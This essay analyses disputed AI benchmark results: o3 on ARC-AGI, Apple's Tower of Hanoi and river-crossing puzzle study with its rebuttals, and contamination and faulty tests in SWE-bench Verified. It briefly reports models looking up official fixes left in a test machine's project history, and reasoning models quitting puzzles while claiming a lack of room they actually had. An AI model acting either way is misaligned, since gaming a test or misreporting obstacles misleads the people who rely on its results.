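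Progress was slower in the contest, where entrants had to work within tight limits. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), which introduced a harder set of puzzles in the same format, reports that each entry that year had 12 hours on four graphics processors to solve 240 tasks, with no internet access. The best entry scored 24% at $0.20 a task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Nobody reached the 85% needed for the grand prize in either 2024 or 2025, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A sceptic could fairly cite this as evidence that small, open models still struggled with the puzzles, but it doesn't show what the largest models could do.

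### Training on the puzzles

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3 on 75% of the public training set, or 300 tasks. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, wrote that this, if true, raised "serious questions" about the announcement. Rythm Garg of OpenAI replied that the tasks were a tiny fraction of the training data and that OpenAI had not tuned the final model specially for ARC.

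Chollet had already told Patel in June that generating millions of puzzles to cover what might be in the test would be cheating, but that some training on ARC-like tasks was acceptable. The best contest entry at the time, by Jack Cole, had trained on millions of generated puzzles and scored 35%. By Chollet's standard, training on 300 tasks from a set published for training was not cheating.

Training on the public tasks could still have inflated o3's score and made the comparison with GPT-4o's 5% unfair. However, Chollet told Patel that the tasks were on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so earlier models trained on GitHub had seen them too. The obvious check was to test a version of o3 that had never trained on the tasks, but ARC Prize said in December that it had not done this.

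The closest substitute came in April 2025, when OpenAI released o3 to the public. OpenAI said it had not trained this version directly on ARC tasks, though some indirect exposure was likely. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports scores of 41% on the low reasoning setting and 53% on the medium one. The medium score counts as failures seven tasks for which o3 returned no answer. On the high setting, o3 answered only 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize left this result off its leaderboard because the answered tasks were probably the easier ones.

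These scores don't show how much of the drop from 75.7% to 53% was due to the missing training, which a sceptic might blame, because OpenAI had also changed the model, reduced its test-time compute, added images and tuned it for chat. But a model with no direct training on the tasks still kept about two-thirds of the rise from GPT-4o's 5% to o3's 75.7%, which limits how much of that rise the training can explain.

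Mitchell applied her objections consistently. She complained that the winners of the 2024 contest, who had reached about 55% on the private tasks, had also relied on extensive training and heavy computation.

### Did o3 search for programs?

Chollet thought of an ordinary language model as a store of small programs learned from human writing. In his view, a prompt retrieves and applies one of these programs, which works for familiar problems but not for a puzzle that needs a new combination of them. In June he had predicted that the winning approach to ARC would combine deep learning with program search, in which a computer tries combinations of simple operations until one fits the examples.

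In December he concluded that o3 was doing something similar. He said he was speculating, but suggested that it searched through possible chains of thought, each of which works like a program written in ordinary language, while a second model judged which looked promising. He compared this to AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that looks ahead through possible moves in board games. The software developer Simon Willison went further and doubted whether o3 still counted as a language model.

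If they were right, the result would support Chollet's view of what language models lacked.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argued against this reading in *OpenAI's o3* (2024). The original cost estimate was about $5,000 a task, which at o1's price of $60 per million tokens implied around 80 million tokens. But the larger run made 1,024 attempts at each task, so each attempt needed only about 78,000 tokens, which a single long chain of thought could account for. People had suspected a search partly because no model could write all 80 million tokens in one continuous chain.

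ARC Prize's own token counts make his case stronger:

- Smaller run: 33.5 million tokens ÷ (100 tasks × 6 attempts) ≈ 56,000 tokens for each attempt.
- Larger run: 5.7 billion tokens ÷ (100 tasks × 1,024 attempts) ≈ 56,000 tokens for each attempt.

The attempts were the same length in both runs, so the larger run looks like the smaller one repeated about 170 times, with more votes to count. The extra money doesn't seem to have paid for a deeper search. These figures can't show what happened within each attempt, but Nat McAleese of OpenAI had described o1 as "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning, and said that o3 came from more of the same training.

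OpenAI has not published o3's design, so outsiders couldn't check McAleese's account. But open models soon showed that it was plausible. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which reasons at length in a single chain of thought. DeepSeek's paper on R1 lists AlphaZero-style search among the methods its researchers tried without success. They also trained a version called R1-Zero without first showing it human-written examples of reasoning, which Chollet had thought o3 depended on. This doesn't prove that o3 worked the same way, but it removes the main reason for thinking that o3 must have contained something more.

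Chollet's claim about search may well be true if "search" includes a chain of thought in which a model tries an idea, finds a mistake and goes back. But a language model trained with reinforcement learning also searches in that looser sense, and Patel's friends had said in June that developers would build such a model. The claim then no longer gives the long-timeline camp a reason to treat o3 as a different kind of system.

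### The remaining failures and ARC-AGI-2

Even in the larger run, o3 failed about 9% of the public tasks, including some that people find very easy. Chollet took these failures as a sign that o3 differs fundamentally from human intelligence.

Mikel Bober-Irizar, an AI researcher, offered a less damaging explanation: models lose track of large grids. He tested this by enlarging the puzzles without changing their solutions, and o1-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, solved 80% fewer of them. People have no such trouble with larger grids. If he is right, o3 failed its hardest puzzles because they were large rather than because it couldn't reason about them. The test also suggests that Chollet was too quick to say in June that models had no problem reading the grids.

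Anyone who explains o3's failures this way also has to apply the explanation to o3's success. If earlier models scored badly because they couldn't keep track of the grids, then o3 may have done well largely because it could. As *o3 oh my* pointed out, that would make the result a smaller advance in general ability than it seemed.

Chollet made a prediction that could help to settle the matter. Early tests suggested to him that ARC-AGI-2 might bring o3's score below 30% even with high compute, while a smart person would still get over 95% without training. (People soon garbled this. One commenter quoted in the roundup took the 30% for a score that o3 had actually received.)

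The new puzzles came out in March 2025. They ask the solver to combine several rules at once and to work out what symbols stand for. The released o3 scored 1.9% on its low setting and 2.9% on medium. *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, a forum post, reports that the December version got about 4% in a partial test with less compute and that nobody had yet tested that version with high compute. Chollet's prediction was about high compute, so it was never quite confirmed, but the scores were so far below 30% that he was very probably right. The early tests made his prediction less risky.

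These scores fit Mitchell's main worry, that o3 might have learned something narrower than the abstractions the puzzles are supposed to test. Her example was a DeepMind system trained to play the video game Breakout. It played extremely well until researchers moved the paddle up a few pixels, and then it played much worse. ARC-AGI-2 was a bigger change, since its puzzles were harder as well as new, but a solver that had acquired the general ability should not have dropped from 76% to 4%.

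By 2026 the best models had passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2. Short-timeline forecasters were right that the failures wouldn't last, but this doesn't show that the failures had been superficial. If fixing them took another year or so of development, o3's low score was an accurate measure of o3. The later scores are also hard to interpret, because developers had had plenty of time to train on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks and similar puzzles. ARC Prize responded in March 2026 with ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the static puzzles with interactive environments.

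### Was ARC ever a test for AGI?

ARC Prize wrote that the benchmark was "not an acid test for AGI", and that it had said so dozens of times that year. Noam Brown of OpenAI agreed that people were reading too much into the score. The record supports discounting the score in this case. Chollet had told Patel in June that solving ARC would not necessarily mean AGI, though it would probably be a huge milestone on the way. A combination of many low-compute contest entries could also score 81% on the private tasks, which is independent evidence that the benchmark was easier to beat than he had hoped.

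But Chollet had also treated low scores as strong evidence. When Patel suggested that larger models were learning to generalise, Chollet answered that, if so, they would do well on ARC. Knoop said that the longer the benchmark went unbeaten, the stronger the argument that progress had stalled. In January 2025 Chollet wrote on Bluesky that failing ARC-AGI-1 shows a near-total inability to adapt, while passing it shows only that a system has some fluid intelligence, his term for the ability to handle unfamiliar problems.

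Like the forum commenter on ARC-AGI-2, Chollet was treating the benchmark as necessary for AGI but not sufficient. Probability theory limits how lopsided such a reading can be. Let L be the long-timeline hypothesis, as before. What someone believes now has to equal the average of what they would believe after each possible result, weighted by how likely they think that result is:

P(L) = P(high score) × P(L | high score) + P(low score) × P(L | low score)

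Suppose a sceptic gives L a probability of 0.8 and thinks there is a 10% chance of a high score within a year. If another year of low scores would raise that probability to 0.82, a high score has to lower it to 0.62. The more confidently the sceptic expects a low score, the less a low score can change their view and the more a high score should. So anyone who had counted low ARC scores as evidence that progress had stalled could not treat o3's high score as irrelevant, even if it fell far short of showing AGI.

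### Did the new paradigm protect the theory?

After December, people on both sides called o3 part of a new paradigm. Jason Wei of OpenAI expected the new paradigm to bring faster progress, since OpenAI had gone from o1 to o3 in three months, while a new generation of pre-trained models took one to two years. (*o3 oh my* put the real gap at four to five months, because OpenAI had held back o1 for safety testing but announced o3 before testing it.) Chollet meant that the old methods had been inadequate. He wrote that nobody could have got this result by giving GPT-4 more compute, and that "further progress is about new ideas".

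Whether this protected Chollet's theory or revised it depends on which of his claims is at issue. He had claimed that larger models trained on more text would never learn to adapt to new problems. The result doesn't contradict this, and he had said in June that something had to be added to them, so he wasn't inventing an exception afterwards. He had also claimed that the missing part would be very hard to build, and that claim held up poorly. OpenAI announced o1 three months after the interview and o3 six months after it, and as far as outsiders can tell, it built them by training a language model with reinforcement learning. Patel's friends had predicted the method and roughly how long it would take.

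The second claim matters much more to a timeline. "Language models need a new idea" implies that AGI is far away only if new ideas of the right size are rare. Chollet accepted that o3 was a surprise when he told people to update their intuitions. But he also described it as a new architecture, which made it easy for others to keep believing that language models were a dead end without asking how long the next new idea would take.

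Scott Alexander takes up that question in a 2026 essay, *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He grants for the sake of argument that AGI needs another discovery as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which dates from 2017. To estimate the wait, he uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a number of years will probably last about as many again. In a simple form of the law, if the current paradigm is *a* years old, the probability that nothing replaces it in the next *t* years is:

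a / (a + t)

The transformer is nine years old, so *a* is 9. The formula gives a 25% chance of a successor within three years, since the chance of no successor is 9/(9 + 3), or 75%, and an even chance within nine years. Alexander dates deep learning as a whole to 2010, which gives a 25% chance of a successor to it within about five years. He concludes that even people who insist that a new paradigm is needed should take the next three to five years seriously.

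The argument is rough because it estimates how often breakthroughs happen from the time since a single one. The next big discovery also might not be the one AGI needs, or AGI might need several. Alexander answers the objection that later discoveries are harder to make by noting that fields usually gain researchers as they grow, which has tended to keep the pace steady. He also thinks companies could scale up a new method quickly because they already have the computing power.

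His list of landmark discoveries includes test-time compute, which he dates to 2024. This is a problem for the long-timeline camp. If o3's method was a paradigm shift, the latest one is only two years old, and the same formula gives an even chance of another that size within two years. If it only extended existing methods, those methods got a language model to solve puzzles that Chollet had doubted one could solve so soon. A sceptic can still argue that AGI needs something much bigger than test-time compute, but has to explain why, and can no longer cite o3's score on ARC-AGI-1 as evidence.

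The five questions give these answers for the main explanations of o3's score:

| Explanation | Stated before the result? | Separately testable? | What did the test find? | Applied to welcome results too? | Predicted anything new? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The score cost too much | Yes, low computation was one of the ideas behind ARC | Yes, by following the price | True in 2024, but by 2026 a better score cost $0.52 a task | Yes, Mitchell also criticised the contest winners | No |
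| OpenAI trained o3 on the puzzles | Yes, but Chollet had objected to millions of puzzles, not 300 | Yes, by testing o3 without that training | The released o3 still got 53%, though OpenAI had changed other things too | Yes, by Mitchell | Yes, a low score on new puzzles, which o3 got, though they were also harder |
| o3 searches for programs and isn't a plain language model | In part, Chollet had predicted that such a system would win | Yes, if OpenAI publishes the design | Token counts, OpenAI staff and R1 all point to single chains of thought with voting | Yes, Chollet also used the lack of search to explain earlier low scores | Yes, that such models would depend on human-written reasoning, which R1-Zero did not |
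| ARC was never a test for AGI | Yes, in June 2024 | In part, by trying other ways to beat it | Cheap contest entries together reached 81% | Only in part, since Chollet and Knoop treated low scores as strong evidence | Yes, that easy puzzles would still defeat o3, and they did |
| Costs would fall | Not about o3, but prices had fallen for earlier models | Yes, by following the price | They fell by a factor of thousands | It applies only to expensive results | Yes, but Chollet predicted it too |
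| The remaining failures were superficial | In part, Patel's friends had blamed the way models received the grids | Yes, by enlarging the grids | o1-mini solved 80% fewer enlarged puzzles | Rarely, though *o3 oh my* saw that it also made o3's success less impressive | Yes, that later models would overcome them, and they did, but nobody has shown that grid size was the reason |

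## Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking", June 2025

Mikel Bober-Irizar had suggested that o3 failed its hardest ARC puzzles because the grids were large, even if it could work out the rules. Six months after o3's result, Apple researchers tested the effect of size in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They took puzzles with simple, fixed rules and made them bigger until the models failed. Newspapers covered the results as a warning about the limits of AI, and critics replied the same month that the test was at fault.

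Apple's researchers chose puzzles because they distrusted maths benchmarks. Models had scored lower on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American school competition, than on the 2024 edition, although people had scored higher on the 2025 one. The researchers therefore suspected that the 2024 questions were in the training data. Puzzles also let them raise the difficulty one step at a time and have a program check every move.

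### The puzzles and the collapse

- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.
- **Checker Jumping:** make equal numbers of red and blue checkers swap sides on a line with one empty space. A checker can slide forward or jump over one checker of the other colour.
- **River Crossing:** take actors and their agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
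- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of lettered blocks, moving only the top block of a stack.

"The Illusion of Thinking" mainly compared models with and without extended reasoning: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3. Some tests also included OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model could use up to 64,000 tokens per answer, and the researchers analysed 25 answers at each size. An answer with even one illegal move was marked wrong.

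The ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models on small puzzles, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but the accuracy of both kinds fell to about zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. As the models approached that point, they also began using fewer tokens to reason, although most had plenty left.

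Shojaee and colleagues then put an algorithm for solving the puzzle in the prompt, and the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. The researchers concluded that current approaches may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

### Why the answers get so long

To move *n* disks, a solver has to move the *n* − 1 smaller disks off the largest, move the largest, and then move the smaller ones back on top. If M(n) is the number of moves needed, then M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1. One disk takes one move, so M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1, and each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer.

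The table uses an estimate of ten tokens per move. The estimate comes from *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply to Apple that Alex Lawsen wrote largely with Anthropic's Claude Opus. The last two columns give the chance of a perfect answer if a model gets each move right with a fixed probability.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Perfect answer at 99% a move | Perfect answer at 99.9% a move |
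|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | under 0.01% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | about 0 | 2% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | about 0 | 0.03% |

Adding a disk roughly squares the chance of success, so a small, steady error rate is enough to produce a sudden collapse. People have read that suddenness as a sign of shallow thinking. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that as puzzles grow, performance should decline gradually if a model is reasoning and fail abruptly if it is pattern matching. But the paper also gives the formula behind the last two columns, which predicts abrupt failure for any solver that makes occasional slips.

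*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports the idea of accumulating slips. Its prompt gave models a rule for finding which disk to move at each step of a ten-disk puzzle: write the move number in binary, then count from the right to the first 1. Move 12 is 1100, so disk 3 moves. Following this rule takes almost no planning, but accuracy still collapsed as the list of moves grew, roughly following the curve that small random errors would produce.

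A constant error rate doesn't explain everything Apple found, though. Claude sometimes made over 100 correct moves with ten disks, but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. If every move had the same chance of error, the first mistake should come at about the same point in both.

### Did the models run out of room?

Lawsen's first version of the reply assumed that a model rewrites its whole list of moves at every step. Token use would then grow with the square of the number of moves, and 64,000 tokens would be enough for only six or seven disks, almost exactly where the models had collapsed. But commenters pointed out that the models didn't do this, and usually went straight to a single final list. The corrected limit is 12 or 13 disks, and Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before it.

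Two replications also count against the explanation that the models ran out of tokens. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek models on up to eight disks. The models still collapsed even though no answer was cut off, but each test was run only once. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, with each request starting where the last one ended. The model still failed consistently with about eight disks or more.

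The token limit explains the failures on Apple's largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles, whose solutions no model could have written out in 64,000 tokens, but not the collapse that began on smaller ones. Shojaee and colleagues removed every puzzle with more than 12 disks when they revised their paper.

### Did they give up?

In the corrected version, Lawsen instead claims that models stop because they predict the answer will be too long. Lawsen cites a replication by a Twitter user, scaling01, in which a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long", but one quotation can't show how often this happens.

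*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026), a later study from MIT, gave six models towers of up to 12 disks, all of which fitted within the models' limits. A panel of language models then read the reasoning to identify failures in which a model had abandoned the puzzle, claiming it lacked room, and the study counted them.

| Model | Share of failures due to giving up |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% |
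| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

The two highest figures belong to the two reasoning models that Apple studied most closely, so Lawsen was right that many of their failures began with a decision to stop. That doesn't mean they would have succeeded if they had continued, though the MIT group has some evidence that they might have done better. Training on only the correct solutions without complaints about length improved accuracy more than training on all the correct solutions, so the gain didn't come only from practice at the puzzle.

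But giving up can't explain where Apple found the mistakes. With eight disks, the first illegal move usually came around move 40 or 50 out of 255. A model that simply stopped writing would have left a short list of legal moves. Giving up also explains far fewer of the failures by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which usually attempted the puzzles it got wrong.

### A program instead of a list

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program in Lua that would print the solution for 15 disks. They wrote it with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials to give a reliable accuracy figure. Writing out the solution itself would take about 330,000 tokens.

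The new prompt seems to close an ordinary elicitation gap, but it also changes the task by asking for a program instead of a list of moves. If Apple wanted to know whether models understand how to solve the puzzle, asking for the list hid an ability they had. But a program doesn't show whether they can carry out a thousand steps without a mistake, because a computer carries out the steps.

Shojaee and colleagues say they meant to test the second ability as part of reasoning. They compare asking for a program to a student asking to use software in an integration exam. They add that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so a model could produce one from memory. This is a fair objection to Lawsen's test, but it also weakens their own finding about the algorithm, because supplying the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi wouldn't help models that could already produce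 it.

They answer that the algorithm also didn't help with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle. However, the algorithm in their prompt for that puzzle was a search that tries every possible move and backs out of dead ends. The model still had to find the solution, so this was a poor test of whether it could follow one it was given.

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) reports a better test. The models were given the best strategy for both puzzles, had no tools, and in one set-up were asked for a single move at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate stayed at or below 8% on every step, so asking several times and taking a vote could correct most slips. In Checker Jumping with 15 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 got most steps right but failed a few of them more than half the time. Voting doesn't help on those steps, because the model keeps choosing the same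 wrong move.

That puzzle takes 255 moves, exactly as many as a tower of eight disks, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. The models ran on a low reasoning setting, and different models got stuck at different steps. Letting them look several moves ahead helped a great deal. The models did fail to follow a supplied procedure, but the failure doesn't look like a fixed limit.

### Crossings that nobody can make

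Lawsen's objection to River Crossing can be checked without an experiment. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet Apple included such puzzles and counted every answer as a failure. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues confirmed the error. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those puzzles from the revised paper, but argued that their finding still held because the models' accuracy had mostly collapsed at three pairs. The three-pair puzzle can be solved in only 11 moves, and Claude typically went wrong by the fourth.

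When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat that holds four. The larger boat makes the puzzle easy, though they present the result as a striking reversal. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is over. Nobody leaves their own agent, so the rule never blocks a move. The solution for 100 pairs takes 197 crossings, so the result does show that a model can write a long list correctly when the pattern is simple. The same model often failed with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where the solver has to plan.

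The objections therefore have to be judged puzzle by puzzle. Every Tower of Hanoi has a solution, so the impossible crossings don't explain any failure there. A crossing with three pairs takes only eleven moves, which fit easily into any model's output, so length doesn't explain the failures on it. Neither objection covers a tower of eight disks or a crossing with three pairs, though listing both can seem to explain the whole study. Gemini solved the crossing with three pairs, which suggests that the failure there was specific to the models Apple tested.

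### Procedures, people and paper

The sceptics' best argument is that a general reasoner should be able to carry out a procedure it knows. Shojaee and colleagues ask how a model that can't do this could be trusted to write complex code or coordinate several tools. This argument doesn't depend on the disputed puzzles.

A defender of the models can answer that people would also make mistakes if they had to recite 1,023 moves without paper. That is very likely true, although none of these studies tested people, and it shows that something able to reason can still fail in this way. But the comparison is too generous to the models, because a reasoning model can write thousands of words before it answers and use them much like paper.

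Su and colleagues had Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1 solve the puzzle one move at a time, using software that blocked illegal moves and reported where every disk was. Even with this help, the models collapsed on smaller puzzles than before, often because they kept returning to earlier positions and repeating the same moves.

How much Apple's results matter for timelines depends largely on whether the forecast is about a model working alone or a system that can run code. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two leading models on a different task that also requires a long chain of exact steps. Without tools, each got 3 out of 100 right at a depth of 127 steps. With tools, the score on long chains was 44 out of 50. The short-timeline hypothesis allows tools, so Apple's results are only weak evidence against it, though tools help only with work that someone can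 turn into a program. The results are stronger evidence against the view that longer thinking alone would make models reliable.

### Newer models

Later models have made some progress on the same puzzles. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 Pro succeed at Blocks World. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that GPT-5-mini solved 73% of a sample of Tower of Hanoi puzzles without special help, and treats this as refuting Apple's paper. But that figure is an average over puzzles of different sizes, so it can't show that accuracy no longer collapses on the larger ones.

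Utsho and colleagues tested GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and four other models on nine puzzles, including three of Apple's. Accuracy still fell sharply beyond a certain puzzle size, often by more than 50%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have repeated Apple's full experiment with the leading models of 2026.

| Explanation | Stated before the result? | Separately testable? | What did the test find? | Applied to welcome results too? | Predicted anything new? |
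|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answers were too long for the output limit | No | Yes, by asking for a few moves at a time | True from 13 disks, false at eight | It applies only to failures | Yes, that shorter requests would prevent the collapse, and they didn't |
| The models gave up | No, Lawsen's corrected reply relied on it after the token sum failed | Yes, by reading their reasoning | True of most failures by Claude 3.7 and R1, but few by some newer models | It applies only to failures | Yes, that training models not to give up would raise accuracy, and it did |
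| Apple should have asked for a program | No | Yes, by asking for one | Models wrote correct programs in a few trials | Not clearly, since it would also make long lists of correct moves less impressive | Yes, that tools would help with other long tasks, and they did |
| Some crossings were impossible | The mathematics was known, but the objection came afterwards | Yes, by proof | True for six or more pairs, irrelevant to three | It applies only to failures | Yes, that models would solve large crossings that were possible, and Gemini did, but with a boat that made them easy |
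| Writing the program only shows memory (the sceptics' reply) | No | Yes, by asking for programs for newly invented puzzles | None of these studies tried it | In part, Apple also blamed unfamiliarity for failures at River Crossing | Yes, that models would fail to write programs for unfamiliar puzzles, which remains unchecked |

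## SWE-bench Verified, leaked answers and broken tests

Some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so no model could have passed them. Programming benchmarks have had a similar fault on a larger scale. The answers to many of their tasks are also on the public internet, which can inflate models' scores.

SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue, usually a report of a bug or a missing feature, that the project's own programmers have already dealt with. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the test works:

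1. The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix.
2. It edits the code without seeing the tests.
3. A program runs two sets of tests on the result. One set failed before the programmers' fix and passed after it, so it checks whether the issue is solved. The other set passed both times, so it checks that nothing else has broken.
4. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

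The programmers wrote these tests to check their own fix, so a different fix can be correct and still fail. In one task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, the reported problem is that a function ignores one of its settings. To pass, the model has to make the function display a warning in the exact words the programmers chose in a discussion the model can't read.

OpenAI therefore had 93 developers review 1,699 of the tasks, three to a task, and dropped any task in which even one reviewer found a serious fault. That removed 68.3% of them. OpenAI chose 500 of the rest and called them SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of these, compared with 16% of the original set. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the reviewers had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones. OpenAI's announcement of the new set also warned that models trained on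 internet text had probably seen some of the tasks. OpenAI had therefore stated both of the later excuses, unfair tests and leaked answers, by August 2024.

The best score reached 74.9% a year later and 80.9% by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, according to *SWE-bench*, an online summary of the model's system card (the report a company publishes with a new model).

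### How to tell whether answers have leaked

The simplest check for memorisation is to compare a model's fix with the official one. If they are much more similar than independent solutions would be, the model has probably memorised the official fix. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a newer programming benchmark, measured this overlap in two ways. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.10 and 0.16, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.08 and 0.14, well below what memorised answers would produce. But this check can miss a model that remembers a fix and rewords it.

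Testers can also ask a model for the answer without showing it the code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each SWE-bench Verified task for up to 15 rounds. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of both the issue and the official fix. All three models could do something similar for at least some tasks. One of OpenAI's examples is weaker evidence, because the comment and lines of code that Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word are ones the official fix deletes, so a model taking the test can read them in the code it is given.

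*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) used a related test, in which models had to name the faulty file without seeing the project's code. Such tests need a control, because a bug report often contains clues to the answer. In *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), which uses bugs from systems that run across many computers, GPT-5.4 identified 21.1% of the relevant functions from the report alone, 17.1% from the report and the issue's identifier, and none from the identifier alone. The model seems to have been reasoning from the report rather than remembering the bug.

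Another way to check for leaks is to compare issues by date. If leaks raise scores, a model should do better on issues from before its training data ends than on later ones. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) recounts that SWE-bench's creators found that difficulty didn't depend on when an issue was resolved. This was reassuring about the models of 2023, but every task in the benchmark now dates from before the leading models' training data ends, so there are no later tasks to compare.

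Testers could write new tasks instead, as long as these are twins of the old ones, equally difficult but never published.

### GSM1k

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test of this kind. GSM8k is a public set of school maths problems from 2021. The researchers had people write 2,108 new problems in the same style, without help from any language model. They discarded those that failed checks, then matched the sizes of the answers to GSM8k's, which left a new set of 1,205 problems called GSM1k.

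They took unusual care to show that the two sets were equally hard. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, another group solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. Two language models released before GSM8k also did about equally well on both sets.

Some newer models did up to 8% worse on GSM1k. The Phi and Mistral families scored lower at almost every size, but the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. So in 2024 a sceptic who blamed leaks for high maths scores was right about several models but wrong about the best ones.

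Memorization explained only part of the gap. Models that were more likely to generate the text of GSM8k tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One model with a large gap showed little sign of having seen the problems, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that its developers had trained it on feedback derived from them. The Llemma models had seen a few of the problems but had hardly any gap. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without one. The company is unlikely to have protected only its largest model from leaks, so that model could probably solve new problems whether or not it had seen the old ones. Finding a leak therefore doesn't show how much it raised the score.

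### Disguising the code

Writing twins for SWE-bench would be much harder, because each one would need a whole software project. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) disguises the existing projects instead. It rewords the issues, renames files and functions, reorders the code and rewrites the parts near the bug, while keeping the program's behaviour the same. For example, Django's "QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite".

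| Model | Original code | Disguised code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% |

Gemini's drop is probably too large to be typical, because the researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of a leak. The other models lost between 6 and 11.2 points. Renaming caused most of the decline, while rewording the issue had almost no effect.

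Leaked answers may not account for the whole drop of up to 11 points, because disguising the code also removes ordinary familiarity with Django, which would count as experience in a human programmer. In one task a model needed 217 actions on the disguised code instead of 37, but reached the same fix. Human judges found that each model could recall something specific about more than 65% of the tasks, though for many of these it was only a file name or the general idea of the fix. The models could recall the actual fix or its tests for more than 18%.

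To test whether the disguise makes the tasks harder, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 tasks from after its release. It solved 17.27% of them, or 19 tasks, both with and without the disguise. This supports their explanation, but the sample is small. If the disguise had reduced the model's successes by the same share as before, it would have solved only four or five fewer tasks, a difference that chance could easily hide.

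Models can also find the answer during the test. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) explains that the public version of SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, can leave the project's later history on the machine, so a model can look up the official fix with an ordinary command. Checking the training data wouldn't reveal this, but testers can delete the history and run the model again. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* says Epoch deletes this history and blocks internet access in its own tests.

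### What the audit of February 2026 found

After progress on SWE-bench Verified slowed, OpenAI audited the benchmark to find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the test. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

The tests for 49 of these tasks accept only one way of writing the solution. In a task from the pylint project, the tests load a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the issue, so any fix that uses another name fails. Another 26 tasks have tests for features that aren't in the issue. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but the official fix dealt with three, and the tests check all of them. The remaining seven tasks have various other faults. Some tests seem to reject even the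 official fix, and *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) lists one such task from Astropy, an astronomy library.

The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because a good model often failed them, so faulty tests would be more common among them. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the full 500, still well above Epoch's earlier estimate of 5–10%. OpenAI didn't review the other 362 in this audit, but o3 solved them consistently, so their tests can't be rejecting most correct solutions. Those tests could still be too lenient, which an audit of failures would miss.

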